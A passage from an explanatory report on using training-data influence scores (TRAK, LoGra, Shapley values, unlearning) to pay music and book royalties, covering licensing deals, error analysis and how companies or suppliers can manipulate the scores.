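Removing high-scored text also can't reveal sentences that taught the model but received low scores. Yu and colleagues could detect these because they knew which documents had taught their invented facts. They traced many failures to the loss used to compute the gradients. If the model gives a word probability p, the word's gradient under the usual loss is 1 − p times its gradient under a loss based on the odds. A word predicted with 99% probability therefore counts for a hundredth as much, and the model often assigns high probability to the words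 that state a well-learned fact. Averaging over the whole document dilutes these words further.

Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based loss and averaged only the highest-scored words in each document. Across six methods, the share of source documents recovered rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The models and documents had not changed, so the earlier misses were due to the method. They also tested real facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered factual accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% before. Averaging only the highest-scored words made little difference in this test, so it may not help with ordinary text.

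The one-name sentences in Sindlinger and colleagues' fact experiment still need a separate removal test. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, including those that stated the fact, so their result doesn't show whether the other sentences mattered. Until someone runs that separate test, a royalty scheme using these scores could pay for passing mentions of Paris and underpay for the text that taught the model where Paris is. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

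### Knowing the location of the cause

Filtering and planting text create tests that an influence method can fail. Before anyone applies the method to a disputed work, its operator can report how often it found text whose location was known. Decoys make such a test harder to pass by relying on surface similarity. *DataDignity* (2026) trained models on fabricated encyclopedia articles and included "anti-documents", which a method must not identify as the source.

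The test also needs a model trained without the item, because knowing where an item is does not establish that it had an effect. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) showed why in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They used 5,000 artificial tasks to train a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and recorded how they had generated each task, including whether it contained a misleading shortcut. They then ranked the tasks by estimated influence on the model's response to shortcuts. The top 5% contained 1.81 times the normal share of shortcut tasks when ranked by TracIn, and 1.60 times when ranked by an influence function. TracIn matched the labels better, but the influence function was better at finding which shortcut tasks mattered, since removing those it ranked highest did more damage than removing those TracIn ranked highest.

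A filtering test needs far less compute than a large set of removals. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, while Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 to train their much smaller models. But Sindlinger and colleagues used a single seed, so they can't say how much their percentages would change with another.

Their largest model had only 356 million parameters, and the evidence on scale is mixed. TrackStar's top sentences stated the fact more often as Chang and colleagues' models grew, whereas K-FAC found reflexive sentences more reliably in models trained on less text. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that experiments on small models can establish causal effects in those models, but only experiments at larger scale can show that the effects carry over. It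 adds that fine-tuning is a doubtful substitute for pretraining, because models tend to memorise text they see repeatedly and forget text they saw once, early on. A method that finds songs planted during fine-tuning might therefore miss songs from pretraining.

The test also requires a property that someone can locate in the text. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns likely to depend on particular sentences, and the filters still missed some of those sentences. An author who says that a model learned their style can't separate the sentences that contain it from those that don't, so a good result on reflexives or capital cities is little evidence about that claim.

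## Music royalties paid from influence scores

Streaming services can divide royalties by counting plays, but a music generator produces new tracks, so it has no plays of its training songs to count. Some researchers and companies want to divide the money by how much each training song influenced the new tracks instead. The music industry is now close to doing this. Collecting societies, which license songs on behalf of writers and publishers, have begun to sign agreements involving companies that sell attribution.

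### The Shapley royalty share

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, treat data owners as partners in a joint venture. They divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It imagines the partners joining one at a time, records how much each one adds on joining, and averages that amount over every possible order. The calculation works as follows:

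1. Train a base model without any of the participating owners' data.
2. Train a further version of it for every combination of owners.
3. For a given output x, compare the probability p_S(x) under the version trained on combination S with the probability under the base model. The logarithm of their ratio is the combination's utility, v(S).
4. Calculate each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero, and divide the royalty in proportion to the results.

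With n owners in the set N, the Shapley value of owner i is

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Suppose two record labels, A and B, supply training data for a model that produces a short melody. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the melody's probability adds one unit.

| Data added to the base model | Probability of the melody | Utility |
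|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0 |
| A only | 8% | 3 |
| B only | 4% | 2 |
| A and B | 16% | 4 |

A adds 3 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. B adds 2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. The labels therefore receive 62.5% and 37.5% of the royalties. Leave-out retraining would score them at 2 and 1, leaving one of the four units unassigned.

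The difference is larger when two owners hold the same material, because leave-out retraining then scores both at zero. If either label's data alone raised the probability to 16%, the Shapley value would give each label a score of 2. Wang and colleagues also apply the rule to the developer, treating it as an extra partner without whom there is no model. In the original example, the developer would keep 54% of the revenue.

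The drawback is that four owners require 16 versions of the model and twenty require more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners, and warn that very small owners would get tiny and possibly noisy shares. To limit the work, they suggest scoring a sample of outputs and applying the average shares to all the revenue.

Their experiments used paintings, logos and text, not music. They fine-tuned models on every combination of four painters, four brands or five collections of text, so they calculated the shares from actual retraining of the fine-tuning stage and didn't need to check them against it separately. They tested whether the shares looked sensible. The expected owner usually scored highest. For a medical abstract, for example, the collection of medical abstracts had the highest score, while a collection of European Parliament proceedings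 had a negative one.

The four brands' data included no Coca-Cola or DHL logos, and the brands' shares for those logos were almost equal. Wang and colleagues see this as a good result because no brand gets a disproportionate amount. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the four brands would divide the whole royalty for a logo that none of them had contributed much to. A scheme could avoid this by paying only when the owners' combined utility exceeded some minimum.

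### Generative Content ID

YouTube's Content ID finds copyrighted recordings in users' videos and directs revenue to their owners. In *Computational Copyright* (2023, since revised), Deng, Jiang and colleagues propose an equivalent for generated music. The platform would pool its subscription, advertising and licensing income. For each generated piece, it would estimate how much each training piece had raised the probability of the model producing it. It would then multiply those scores by a measure of the generated piece's use, such as its number of streams.

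TRAK or LoGra is used to estimate the scores. Because the behaviour being attributed is a log-probability, the score for a passage is the sum of the scores for its individual notes and other events. If a film-maker used only ten seconds of a track, a platform could therefore pay for those ten seconds without running a new attribution.

Deng and colleagues checked their method against retraining with a random-removal test much like the LDS. They tested two models, one trained on 5,000 passages of piano music and the other fine-tuned on 28,000 passages from transcribed pop songs.

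| Method | Correlation with retraining, piano | Correlation with retraining, pop |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| TRAK | 0.301 | 0.366 |
| LoGra | 0.354 | 0.410 |

Deng and colleagues call this a faithful approximation, which is generous given that a correlation of 0.41 puts two random subsets in the right order only about 64% of the time. Seed noise in the retrained models may account for some of the shortfall. The scores clearly carry information, but the test provides little evidence about whether one song's payment is right. Both models also produce written music, whereas many commercial services generate audio.

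The same tests give a strong reason not to base royalties on how much a training song resembles the output. On the pop songs, three measures of musical similarity correlated with retraining results at only 0.014 to 0.068. They did pick out the few passages with the highest influence scores, but passages with strongly *negative* scores also tended to sound more like the output than average. A listening study with 15 students found the same pattern, so the problem wasn't just a mismatch between the software's measurements and human hearing.

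Deng and colleagues then removed passages that had high influence scores but low similarity. On average over five runs, the retrained model predicted a generated sample less well than it did after random removals. A scheme that based royalties on similarity would have paid little or nothing for these "hidden influencers".

A platform must also decide how many works should earn royalties from each output. Deng and colleagues simulated 500 outputs and divided the royalties among the K highest-scoring passages, either equally or with larger shares for higher ranks. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when almost all the money goes to a few. The table compares their equal-split results with those expected if the platform drew the K passages at random.

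| Passages paid per output | Gini, highest scores | Gini, random draw | Top 1%'s share, equal split | Top 1%'s share, weighted by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.98 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 0.864 | 0.85 | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 0.466 | 0.41 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 0.262 | 0.19 | 2.6% | 10.8% |

Platforms can adjust K to make incomes more or less equal, as Deng and colleagues say, but most of this effect has nothing to do with influence. With one payment per output, at least 98% of the passages earn nothing, however the platform chooses which ones to pay. A more equal distribution is therefore not evidence that the scores are accurate.

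### Making the model forget the generated track

Sony AI's method produces unlearning estimates. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, trained a music generator on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of audio. Making it forget each track in turn would take 115,000 rounds of unlearning, so they make it forget the generated track once instead. If θ₀ stands for the original parameters and θ′ for those after forgetting, the score of training track z is the rise in its loss:

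$$\tau(z)=L(z,\theta')-L(z,\theta_0)$$

The update that produces θ′ changes the model's parameters to raise the loss on the generated track. It changes a parameter less if the model's fit to the rest of the training data depends on it more, as measured by a matrix called the Fisher information. Choi and colleagues simplify this matrix by treating each parameter separately.

Swapping the two tracks works only if their effects on each other are symmetrical. They are for a very small update, because the score is then proportional to the product of the two tracks' gradients, adjusted for curvature. This makes the score close to an influence function with a heavily simplified Hessian, so the method is subject to the errors of that approximation even though it is described in terms of forgetting.

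Choi and colleagues report no retraining check. In their main test, self-retrieval, they made the model forget one of its training tracks and checked whether that track ranked first. With the best settings, it did for all 40 tracks they tried. This is an easy test, since directly raising a track's loss ought to affect that track most. It resembles the case where the model outputs an exact copy, but most royalties would be for outputs that copy nothing exactly.

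The self-retrieval test also missed a fault that could have led a royalty scheme to overpay the owners of short tracks at other musicians' expense. The model pads short tracks with silence. When the method counted this padding during both forgetting and scoring, the forgotten track's average rank was about 6,616. Leaving the padding out of both steps brought the average rank to 1, a perfect result, but some short tracks then kept appearing in the rankings for different tracks. Choi and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving the padding out of the forgetting step only.

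Finally, they generated 16 tracks and compared the unlearning scores with those of four other methods. The correlation was 0.56 with similarity inside the model, 0.46 with CLAP (a separate audio model), and 0.32 and 0.11 with the other two. None of these correlations shows which method is right. The agreement with CLAP also comes partly from the design, because Choi and colleagues had used CLAP similarity to help choose their settings. Liu and colleagues' good result with unlearning on small photographs doesn't validate this method for music either.

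Press coverage claimed more than the research showed. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the genAI blender* (2026) notes that a widely repeated report described the technology as assigning 30% of a track to the Beatles and 10% to Queen. The method produces a score for each training track, not a percentage for each artist, and converting scores into percentages requires a separate choice of formula. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 become shares of 50%, 33% and 17% if divided in proportion, but 67%, 24% and 9% under softmax, a common formula that exaggerates differences.

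Cost is another obstacle. Rescoring all the training tracks for one output took about five hours on eight high-end graphics processors, which Complete Music Update prices at around $250.

### The agreements so far

STIM, the Swedish collecting society, signed what it described as the world's first licence of its kind in September 2025, as Desmarais (2025) reported. The first licensee was Songfox, a start-up that lets users make covers and AI-generated songs. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, a licensee must use an approved attribution provider to report which works influenced each output and by how much. STIM's preferred provider is Sureel.

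STIM's licence uses influence scores for only part of the money. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the licensed works. It intends to divide the payment for generated music by attribution, but where attribution isn't reliable it will use a substitute rule based on how the service used the works in training. At first, licensees send STIM monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. The launch statement, CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, promises revenues that are "auditable in real time", while STIM's guidance calls attribution "relatively new and untested". Both can be true, because an auditor can trace every payment to a score without knowing whether the score is right.

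STIM has kept the trial small by including only works whose writers and publishers had individually agreed. Mistakes should therefore affect few people while STIM tests the system.

SOCAN, STIM's Canadian counterpart, has not gone as far. In July 2026, it named Musical AI as an approved partner for attribution and agreed to explore how to use the company's reports, which separate influence on the recording from influence on the composition (SOCAN, 2026). Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) notes that the agreement does not immediately create a royalty system. In September, SOCAN sued the music generator Suno, basing its case on outputs that it says reproduce members' songs, not on influence scores.

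Maestro, a music generator from Beatoven.ai, comes closest to a scheme that pays royalties from influence scores. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Beatoven.ai launches ‘fully licensed’ music AI model*, Musical AI will track which licensed songs contribute to each output, and Beatoven.ai promises continuing royalties on that basis. This promise is weaker evidence than a record of payments. WebWire's *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock ‘Fair AI’ Licensing Revenue* announced a similar arrangement between Sureel and the distributor Symphonic in July 2026. In November, Symphonic also signed a licence with the AI company Sonilo. Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says that questions about royalties remain.

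It is hard to tell from public statements whether these companies' scores are causal estimates. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that Musical AI and Sureel promise to track influence at the model level, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide divide money by each owner's share of the dataset. Access to a model's internals doesn't make a score causal. Sony AI's method has that access, but nobody has shown that it predicts the effects of retraining in music. SOCAN's announcement and STIM's licence terms give no error rates and describe no retraining check.

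Who owns the attribution company also matters. STIM's licence requires neutral, third-party technology, but Warner Music Group agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*). Warner owns record labels and a music publisher, so it could gain or lose money from Sureel's scores. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) says that Sureel will keep operating as an independent platform. That may keep the scores neutral, but rival labels would have better reason to trust them if outsiders could test the error rates.

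### How errors in scores become errors in payments

Some errors in influence scores average out over the many tracks a music service produces. But every track from one model comes from the same training run, so errors from that run recur in every track, as do errors from the attribution method.

Suppose each song in a training set truly deserves $10 a year. On any one generated track, the method's score for a song is typically wrong by ten times the song's true contribution, and these errors are independent from track to track. Luck in the training run shifts each song's score by another 100%, up or down, on every track the model makes. The method also underrates quiet piano pieces by 20%, perhaps because of how it handles silence. For a catalogue of n quiet piano pieces, scored on T generated tracks, the typical error as a fraction of the correct payment is

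$$\sqrt{\frac{10^2}{nT}+\frac{1^2}{n}+0.2^2}$$

The three terms are the track-by-track error, the seed error and the bias. The table shows each of them separately.

| Source of error | 4 songs ($40 due) | 10,000 songs ($100,000 due) |
|---|---|---|
| Track-by-track error, 100 tracks scored | 50%, or $20 | 1%, or $1,000 |
| Track-by-track error, 1,000,000 tracks scored | 0.5%, or $0.20 | 0.01%, or $10 |
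| Seed error, any number of tracks | 50%, or $20 | 1%, or $1,000 |
| Bias, any number of tracks | 20%, or $8 | 20%, or $20,000 |

Scoring a million tracks almost eliminates the first kind of error, but the writer of four songs can still expect a payment that is off by about half. Seed error has little effect on the large catalogue because overestimates and underestimates cancel across its songs. The catalogue's payment is still biased, however many songs it has or tracks the service scores. Because the bias affects only one kind of music, it doesn't cancel when the service divides the pool.

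The large catalogue's advantage depends on its songs' seed errors being uncorrelated. If the correlation between every pair is 0.1, the catalogue's seed error rises from 1% to about 32%. The errors could be correlated like this if many of the songs sound alike.

A service could reduce seed error by averaging scores from several independently trained models. Using four would halve the small catalogue's seed error to 25% but require three more training runs. A service that trains a new model every year gets some of this averaging without extra runs, but the songwriter would have to wait four years for the same improvement. If the contract pays for influence on the model in use, part of the seed variation is a real difference in influence, not an error, though the songwriter's income still depends on luck.

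The example also suggests that scoring a larger sample is a poor use of money. Scoring 1,000 sampled tracks reduces the small catalogue's track-by-track error to 16%, and scoring 10,000 reduces it to 5%. At $250 per track, the larger sample would cost $2.5 million and would not reduce the 50% seed error. Wang and colleagues are therefore right that sampling is a reasonable way to save computation, as long as a track's price is unrelated to who influenced it.

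#### Why negative scores matter

Averaging works only if the service adds up the scores before discarding any. Suppose a song's true contribution is 1, but its score is 11 on half of the tracks and −9 on the other half. The average is 1. If the service replaces each negative score with zero, the average becomes 5.5. A song with no influence, scored at 10 half the time and −10 the other half, then gets an average of 5. The two songs would earn almost the same amount, and scoring more tracks would only bring their averages closer to these wrong values.

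Wang and colleagues' rule replaces negative scores with zero for each output. Paying only the K highest-scoring works, as in Deng and colleagues' simulation, can cause a similar distortion. A royalty contract should therefore specify whether the service removes negative scores before or after adding up scores across the year's outputs. The order could affect payments more than the choice between two attribution methods.

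### A rough score or a flat rate

The best defence of influence-based royalties is that no system for dividing music money is exact. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose", since music markets already rely on samples, proxies, reporting thresholds and negotiated rules. Musicologize makes a similar point about Content ID, which mistakenly flags public-domain recordings but still distributes real money and prevents worse problems. If the alternative is arbitrary, even a rough score could bring payments closer to what people contributed.

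Whether influence scores are more accurate than a flat rate per song depends on how large their errors are compared with the differences they are supposed to measure. Suppose the true influence per song of the catalogues in the example typically differs from the average by 40%. A flat rate would then typically be wrong by 40%. After a million tracks, the influence scores would be wrong by about 20% for the record company's large catalogue and 54% for the songwriter's small one, making them more accurate than the flat rate for the company but less accurate for the songwriter.

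A scheme could also combine the score with the flat rate. If the scores' errors are unrelated to the true contributions, giving a third of the weight to the score and two thirds to the flat rate reduces the small catalogue's error to about 32%, lower than with either alone. STIM's licence already combines the approaches differently, dividing one stream of money equally and the other by attribution. But choosing sensible weights requires knowing the error rates, so a claim that attribution is good enough still needs evidence from retraining.

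Flat payments don't need that evidence. Deng and colleagues note that the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement over pirated books was worth $1.5 billion. It assigns the same sum to each eligible book, roughly $3,000 before legal fees, regardless of which books influenced Anthropic's models. Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays photographers and artists according to how much of their content is in the datasets it licenses to AI developers. Both methods are easy to calculate, and owners can estimate their payments from a count of works.

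A flat rate pays as much for a song that barely affected the model as for one that shaped it, and it favours owners who can supply many minor works. Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* criticises simple similarity methods because they "reward quantity over quality", and counting songs has the same problem. Influence scores could in principle do better, although owners may be able to manipulate them too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could raise their Shapley share by submitting copies of their own data.

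Another common objection is that flat payments stop musicians from sharing in an AI company's growth. Deng and colleagues and Venable both criticise one-time payments for this reason. But how often to pay and how to divide the money are separate questions. A service could put 10% of its revenue into a pool each year and divide it equally among the licensed songs. Payments would then grow with revenue, and no one would have to estimate influence.

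The two kinds of scheme also lead to different disputes. Under a flat rate, a songwriter who thinks a payment is too low can ask whether the service counted all of their songs, which can be checked against an index of the training data. Under an influence scheme, the index shows only whether the songs were eligible. To show that the score was wrong, the songwriter would need access to the model, an agreed specification and enough retraining to distinguish the error from seed noise. This would cost far more than the $40 in the example.

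## Book royalties that fall after further training

The errors in royalty scores considered so far were accidental. Once money depends on the scores, the people who train the model and supply its data have reasons to influence them. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested how far an AI company could lower its royalty bill without breaking the rules of an influence-based scheme. The company in the experiment could not alter the authors' data, the attribution method or the scores. It could only continue training its own model, and doing so reduced the authors' pay.

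### Twenty books and one dollar

Keating and colleagues trained a language model with 11 million parameters on 20 popular public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Middlemarch*. The model writes one character at a time. They treated 15 of the books as earning royalties and the other five as free for the company to use, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books.

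To work out the payments, they took ten excerpts from each book, had the model continue each one, and picked five points in every continuation. At each of the 1,000 points, they ranked the training passages by their influence on the next character and assigned equal payments to the top 1,000, a rule taken from Deng and colleagues' proposal for music. The company kept any money assigned to the free books.

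The company then fine-tuned the model on the 15 authors' books. In all versions but one, it also made the model unlearn the five free books, using updates that raised the model's loss on them. The table shows the authors' share of each royalty dollar, how often a language-model judge matched a continuation to the right book, and how often the model correctly predicted the next character in authors' text kept out of training.

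| Further training | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Matched to right book | Next character correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | $0.65 | $0.67 | 82.4% | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 79.2% | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 82.1% | 48.4% |

Fine-tuning alone cut the authors' pay by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra. With strong unlearning, pay fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. The worst-hit author's share under TRAK fell from 13 cents to about one cent.

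An equal payment per book would have given the authors $0.75 in total, because they owned 15 of the 20 books. The scheme initially gave them slightly less, $0.72. That figure is not evidence that the scores were informative, since picking passages at random would also have given the authors about three quarters of the money. After strong unlearning, TRAK assigned an average of 1.7 cents to each author's book and 14.8 cents to each free one, whereas a flat rate would still have paid 5 cents per book.

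### Why well-learned text scores low

TRAK and LoGra rely on gradients from the finished model. A passage that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so it can score low even if the model learned a lot from it earlier in training. This is why the source documents in Yu and colleagues' tests often scored low.

Suppose a passage's score is its similarity to the output multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the passage's next character. An author's passage has a similarity of 0.9 and a free passage has 0.3. If p is 0.5 for both, they score 0.45 and 0.15. Fine-tuning then raises p to 0.9 for the author's passage, and unlearning lowers it to 0.2 for the free one. The scores become 0.09 and 0.24, so the free passage now ranks first, although neither passage's similarity to the output has changed.

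Hammoudeh and Lowd had already described this bias, which they call a low-loss penalty, in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). Influence estimates can also be too high. In experiments reported in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024), influence functions repeatedly gave high scores to examples with large gradients, even when retraining without them changed the model very little or not at all.

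*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes one remedy, scaling every gradient to the same length. In the example above, this would keep the author's passage in first place. But Sindlinger and colleagues blamed the same kind of scaling for giving uninformative sentence fragments high scores, so it may replace one error with another.

Keating and colleagues did not retrain the model without individual books, so they had no correct payment to compare the scores with. They rely on the argument that extra training on a book should not make it count for less. This is convincing for fine-tuning but less so for unlearning, because a company that trains a model to suppress the free books is still using those books to change it. Few people would say that this use deserves a royalty, but a method that measures any kind of influence could reasonably detect it.

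### Whether the model kept its value

A company could avoid royalties by not using the authors' books, so the result matters only if the model keeps what it gained from them. Keating and colleagues say it does, citing the judge's scores. The judge, GPT-4o, received each continuation with a list of the 20 titles and chose the book it sounded most like. Its success rate rose from 67% to 82%, so the authors' styles had become easier to recognise.

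However, strong unlearning made the model less accurate, raising the share of characters it got wrong in unseen authors' text from 32% to 52%. Fine-tuning alone raised the error rate to 40%. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the model learned the particular passages at the expense of the language in general. Overfitting could also explain the judge's scores, because a model that repeats fictional characters' names and stock phrases is easy to recognise. The experiment shows that recognisable style and royalties can move in opposite directions, but it does not show that the company kept the full value of the books.

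Whether a company would accept the damage to its model depends on how much it pays in royalties. If the royalty pool is 10% of revenue, strong unlearning saves 4.6% of revenue under TRAK, and fine-tuning alone saves 0.7%. A commercial developer would probably lose more than 4.6% of its revenue if its model became that much worse. The smaller saving is more worrying because it could come from fine-tuning that the company wanted to do anyway. Unlearning public-domain novels has no such obvious purpose, so a contract could forbid it or require the company to justify it.

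The smaller cuts are also the least certain, because Keating and colleagues give no error bars and part of a 7% change could be noise from training. The model is also tiny by commercial standards, and it went through its 20 books 41 times, whereas a large language model may be trained on a given book only once or a few times. In a separate demonstration, they trained a model on two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*. Further training cut George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star from $0.45 to $0.10 under TRAK, but this is only one example from a model with two sources.

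### Equally accurate models with different royalty bills

A developer that knows the attribution method can change the scores with much less damage to the model. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) picked a training image at random and adjusted an image classifier until that image had the highest influence score. They succeeded for 64% to 88% of images, depending on the dataset, and accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. They did not tamper with the data or the score calculation. Their classifiers were logistic regressions, so a large network might be harder to manipulate, but it also has far more parameters to adjust.

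Yadav and colleagues suggest that further training can lower book royalties because models with nearly the same behaviour can have different influential examples. A good validation score can therefore mislead, since a test such as the LDS uses models that nobody chose to reduce royalties, while a company that pays royalties can choose its model for that purpose.

Suppose a company can train equally good models in many ways, and the total royalties owed to authors vary between them by 20% by chance. If it picks a model without knowing the royalties for each, it pays the right amount on average. If it trains ten and releases the one with the lowest royalties, it underpays by about 31% on average. This happens even though the attribution method is as accurate as before on a typical model, because the company has selected a model with unusually low royalties.

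Yadav and colleagues propose two defences. The first is a cryptographic proof that the company trained the model as declared. This would expose hidden adjustments, but not fine-tuning on the authors' books, which a company could declare. The second is to check that the model has reached a minimum of its training loss, an assumption behind influence functions. Large language models would often fail this check even if nobody had manipulated them, because developers usually stop training before that point.

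### Suppliers who raise their own scores

Suppliers can also exploit the same bias by submitting data that the model predicts poorly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a supplier who contributes to a model that the developer updates regularly. The supplier cannot see the other training data or anyone's scores, and may make only small changes to real data. For each test output, the 100 highest-scoring training items earn equal payments.

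The tests covered two supplier strategies. In the *shadow attack*, the supplier trains imitation models on similar data and alters its own items to score well on them. In the *outlier attack*, it queries only the developer's existing model, looking for small changes that make its items harder to predict. The table shows the supplier's share of the payments. In the three image tests, the supplier contributed 100 of 11,000 training images.

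| Model and attribution method | Unaltered data | Shadow attack | Outlier attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, influence function | 0.98% | 4.77% | 6.31% | 0.97% |
| Small image network, TRAK | 1.12% | 4.67% | 6.68% | 1.17% |
| Larger image network, TRAK | 0.95% | 2.13% | 1.76% | 1.25% |
| Small language model, TRAK | 0.35% | not tested | 0.92% | not tested |

The random changes were the same size as the deliberate ones and made almost no difference on the first two models. On the larger network, they account for over a third of the outlier attack's gain, so the attack itself achieved less than the full gain. For the language model, which was trained on Shakespeare, the supplier swapped words in 20 passages. The supplier's share rose to 2.6 times the original, although the supplier never learned which attribution method the developer used.

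Gao and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*. Ten participants trained a shared image classifier on their own private data and sent only their updates to a central server, which scored each participant with a version of the Shapley value. The lowest-scoring participant then added a few synthetic images to its data, mostly of types it lacked, and tuned them to push the shared model in the direction it was already moving. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, this participant rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. A standard filter for suspicious updates caught it in at most 2% of rounds, while picking one participant at random would have caught it in 10%.

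The participant may have deserved some of this higher score, since synthetic images that improve the shared model are a contribution. In one combination, the model's accuracy rose from 70% to 77%. In another, the participant's climb to fifth place is harder to justify because accuracy fell from 73% to 70%.

Suppliers can manipulate even exact retraining if they control the data that goes into it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, studied suppliers who take part in the retraining runs without handing over their data. A supplier can sabotage the run that leaves out one of its batches, which makes the missing batch look indispensable. In their experiments, this raised a supplier's Shapley value by up to 210% and its leave-out score by four orders of magnitude. Keating and colleagues rule this out by giving the independent scorer its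 own copies of the books.

A supplier can also gain by pretending to be several people. Suppose A and B each hold half of a translated text, and neither half is useful alone. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. If A splits its half between two accounts, all three accounts are necessary, so each gets 1/3 and A collects 2/3. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a similar example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no scheme can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also remove the incentive to split.

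### Payment rules and tests for self-interested parties

A payment rule is incentive-compatible if honest behaviour is each participant's best strategy. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, show that leave-out and Shapley payments are not incentive-compatible when suppliers report their own costs. The paper recommends the Myerson payment from auction theory, which covers a supplier's reported cost and adds enough that the supplier cannot gain by lying about it. But this rule addresses false cost reports and would not stop a company from fine-tuning its model.

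Burnat and Davidson address copying by grouping near-identical items and paying each group once. In their simulations, a supplier who used both duplicates and false names earned 1.74 times its honest payment under the ordinary Shapley rule and 0.96 times under theirs. Splitting a dataset without duplication still earned 1.6 times the honest payment, because nothing in the data linked the accounts. Preventing this requires verified ownership, which a collecting society is better placed to provide than an algorithm.

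Another proposal is to keep part of the scoring secret. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) warns that suppliers will target a scoring rule once they can see it, and recommends scoring them on data they don't know. This makes it harder to tailor data to the test, but gives little protection against a bias that many methods share. The outlier attack and Keating and colleagues' fine-tuning both exploited such a bias, and neither relied on knowledge of the method.

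A simpler defence is to let less money depend on the score. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a contract with a fixed fee and a royalty, where the royalty rate rises with the score's accuracy and falls with the creator's dislike of unpredictable income. To measure accuracy, they fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues and retrained it with each catalogue left out in turn. At most one catalogue had scores accurate enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee. They designed the rule to handle noisy scores, but it also limits the effect of manipulation. If the book scheme divided 90% of the money equally and 10% by TRAK, strong unlearning would lower the authors' share only from about $0.75 to $0.70.

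Comparing methods can also expose manipulation. TRAK and LoGra both gave the authors $0.72 at first, but their figures differed by $0.34 after strong unlearning. An auditor who saw such a gap appear after an update would have good reason to ask what the company had changed. The contract should name both methods in advance, because *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

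Keating and colleagues want researchers to test payment schemes with authors, companies and users who follow the rules but pursue their own interests. Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, DataMarket-Gym, already does this for suppliers, with attacks that include copying, false names and selecting data to suit the test. For developers, a tester could give one team a trained model and a bonus for every cent it cuts from the royalty bill, with a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. A second team would then repeat the whole training process, including the first team's changes, leaving out one book at a time to find out whether the books' real influence had fallen as much as their royalties. With 20 books and five seeds, that would take 100 training runs with a book left out and five with all the books, which is practical for a model of 11 million parameters but not for a commercial one.

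## GEMA against OpenAI and Suno: proof that songs were in a model

Songwriters who have no royalty contract with an AI company can sue it instead. GEMA, the German collecting society, has won two such cases in the Munich Regional Court I, against OpenAI in November 2025 and against the music generator Suno in July 2026. In both cases, GEMA compared particular songs with the models' outputs and convinced the court that the songs were in the models. In the Suno case, neither side's evidence on that point included an influence estimate.

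### Nine lyrics and six compositions

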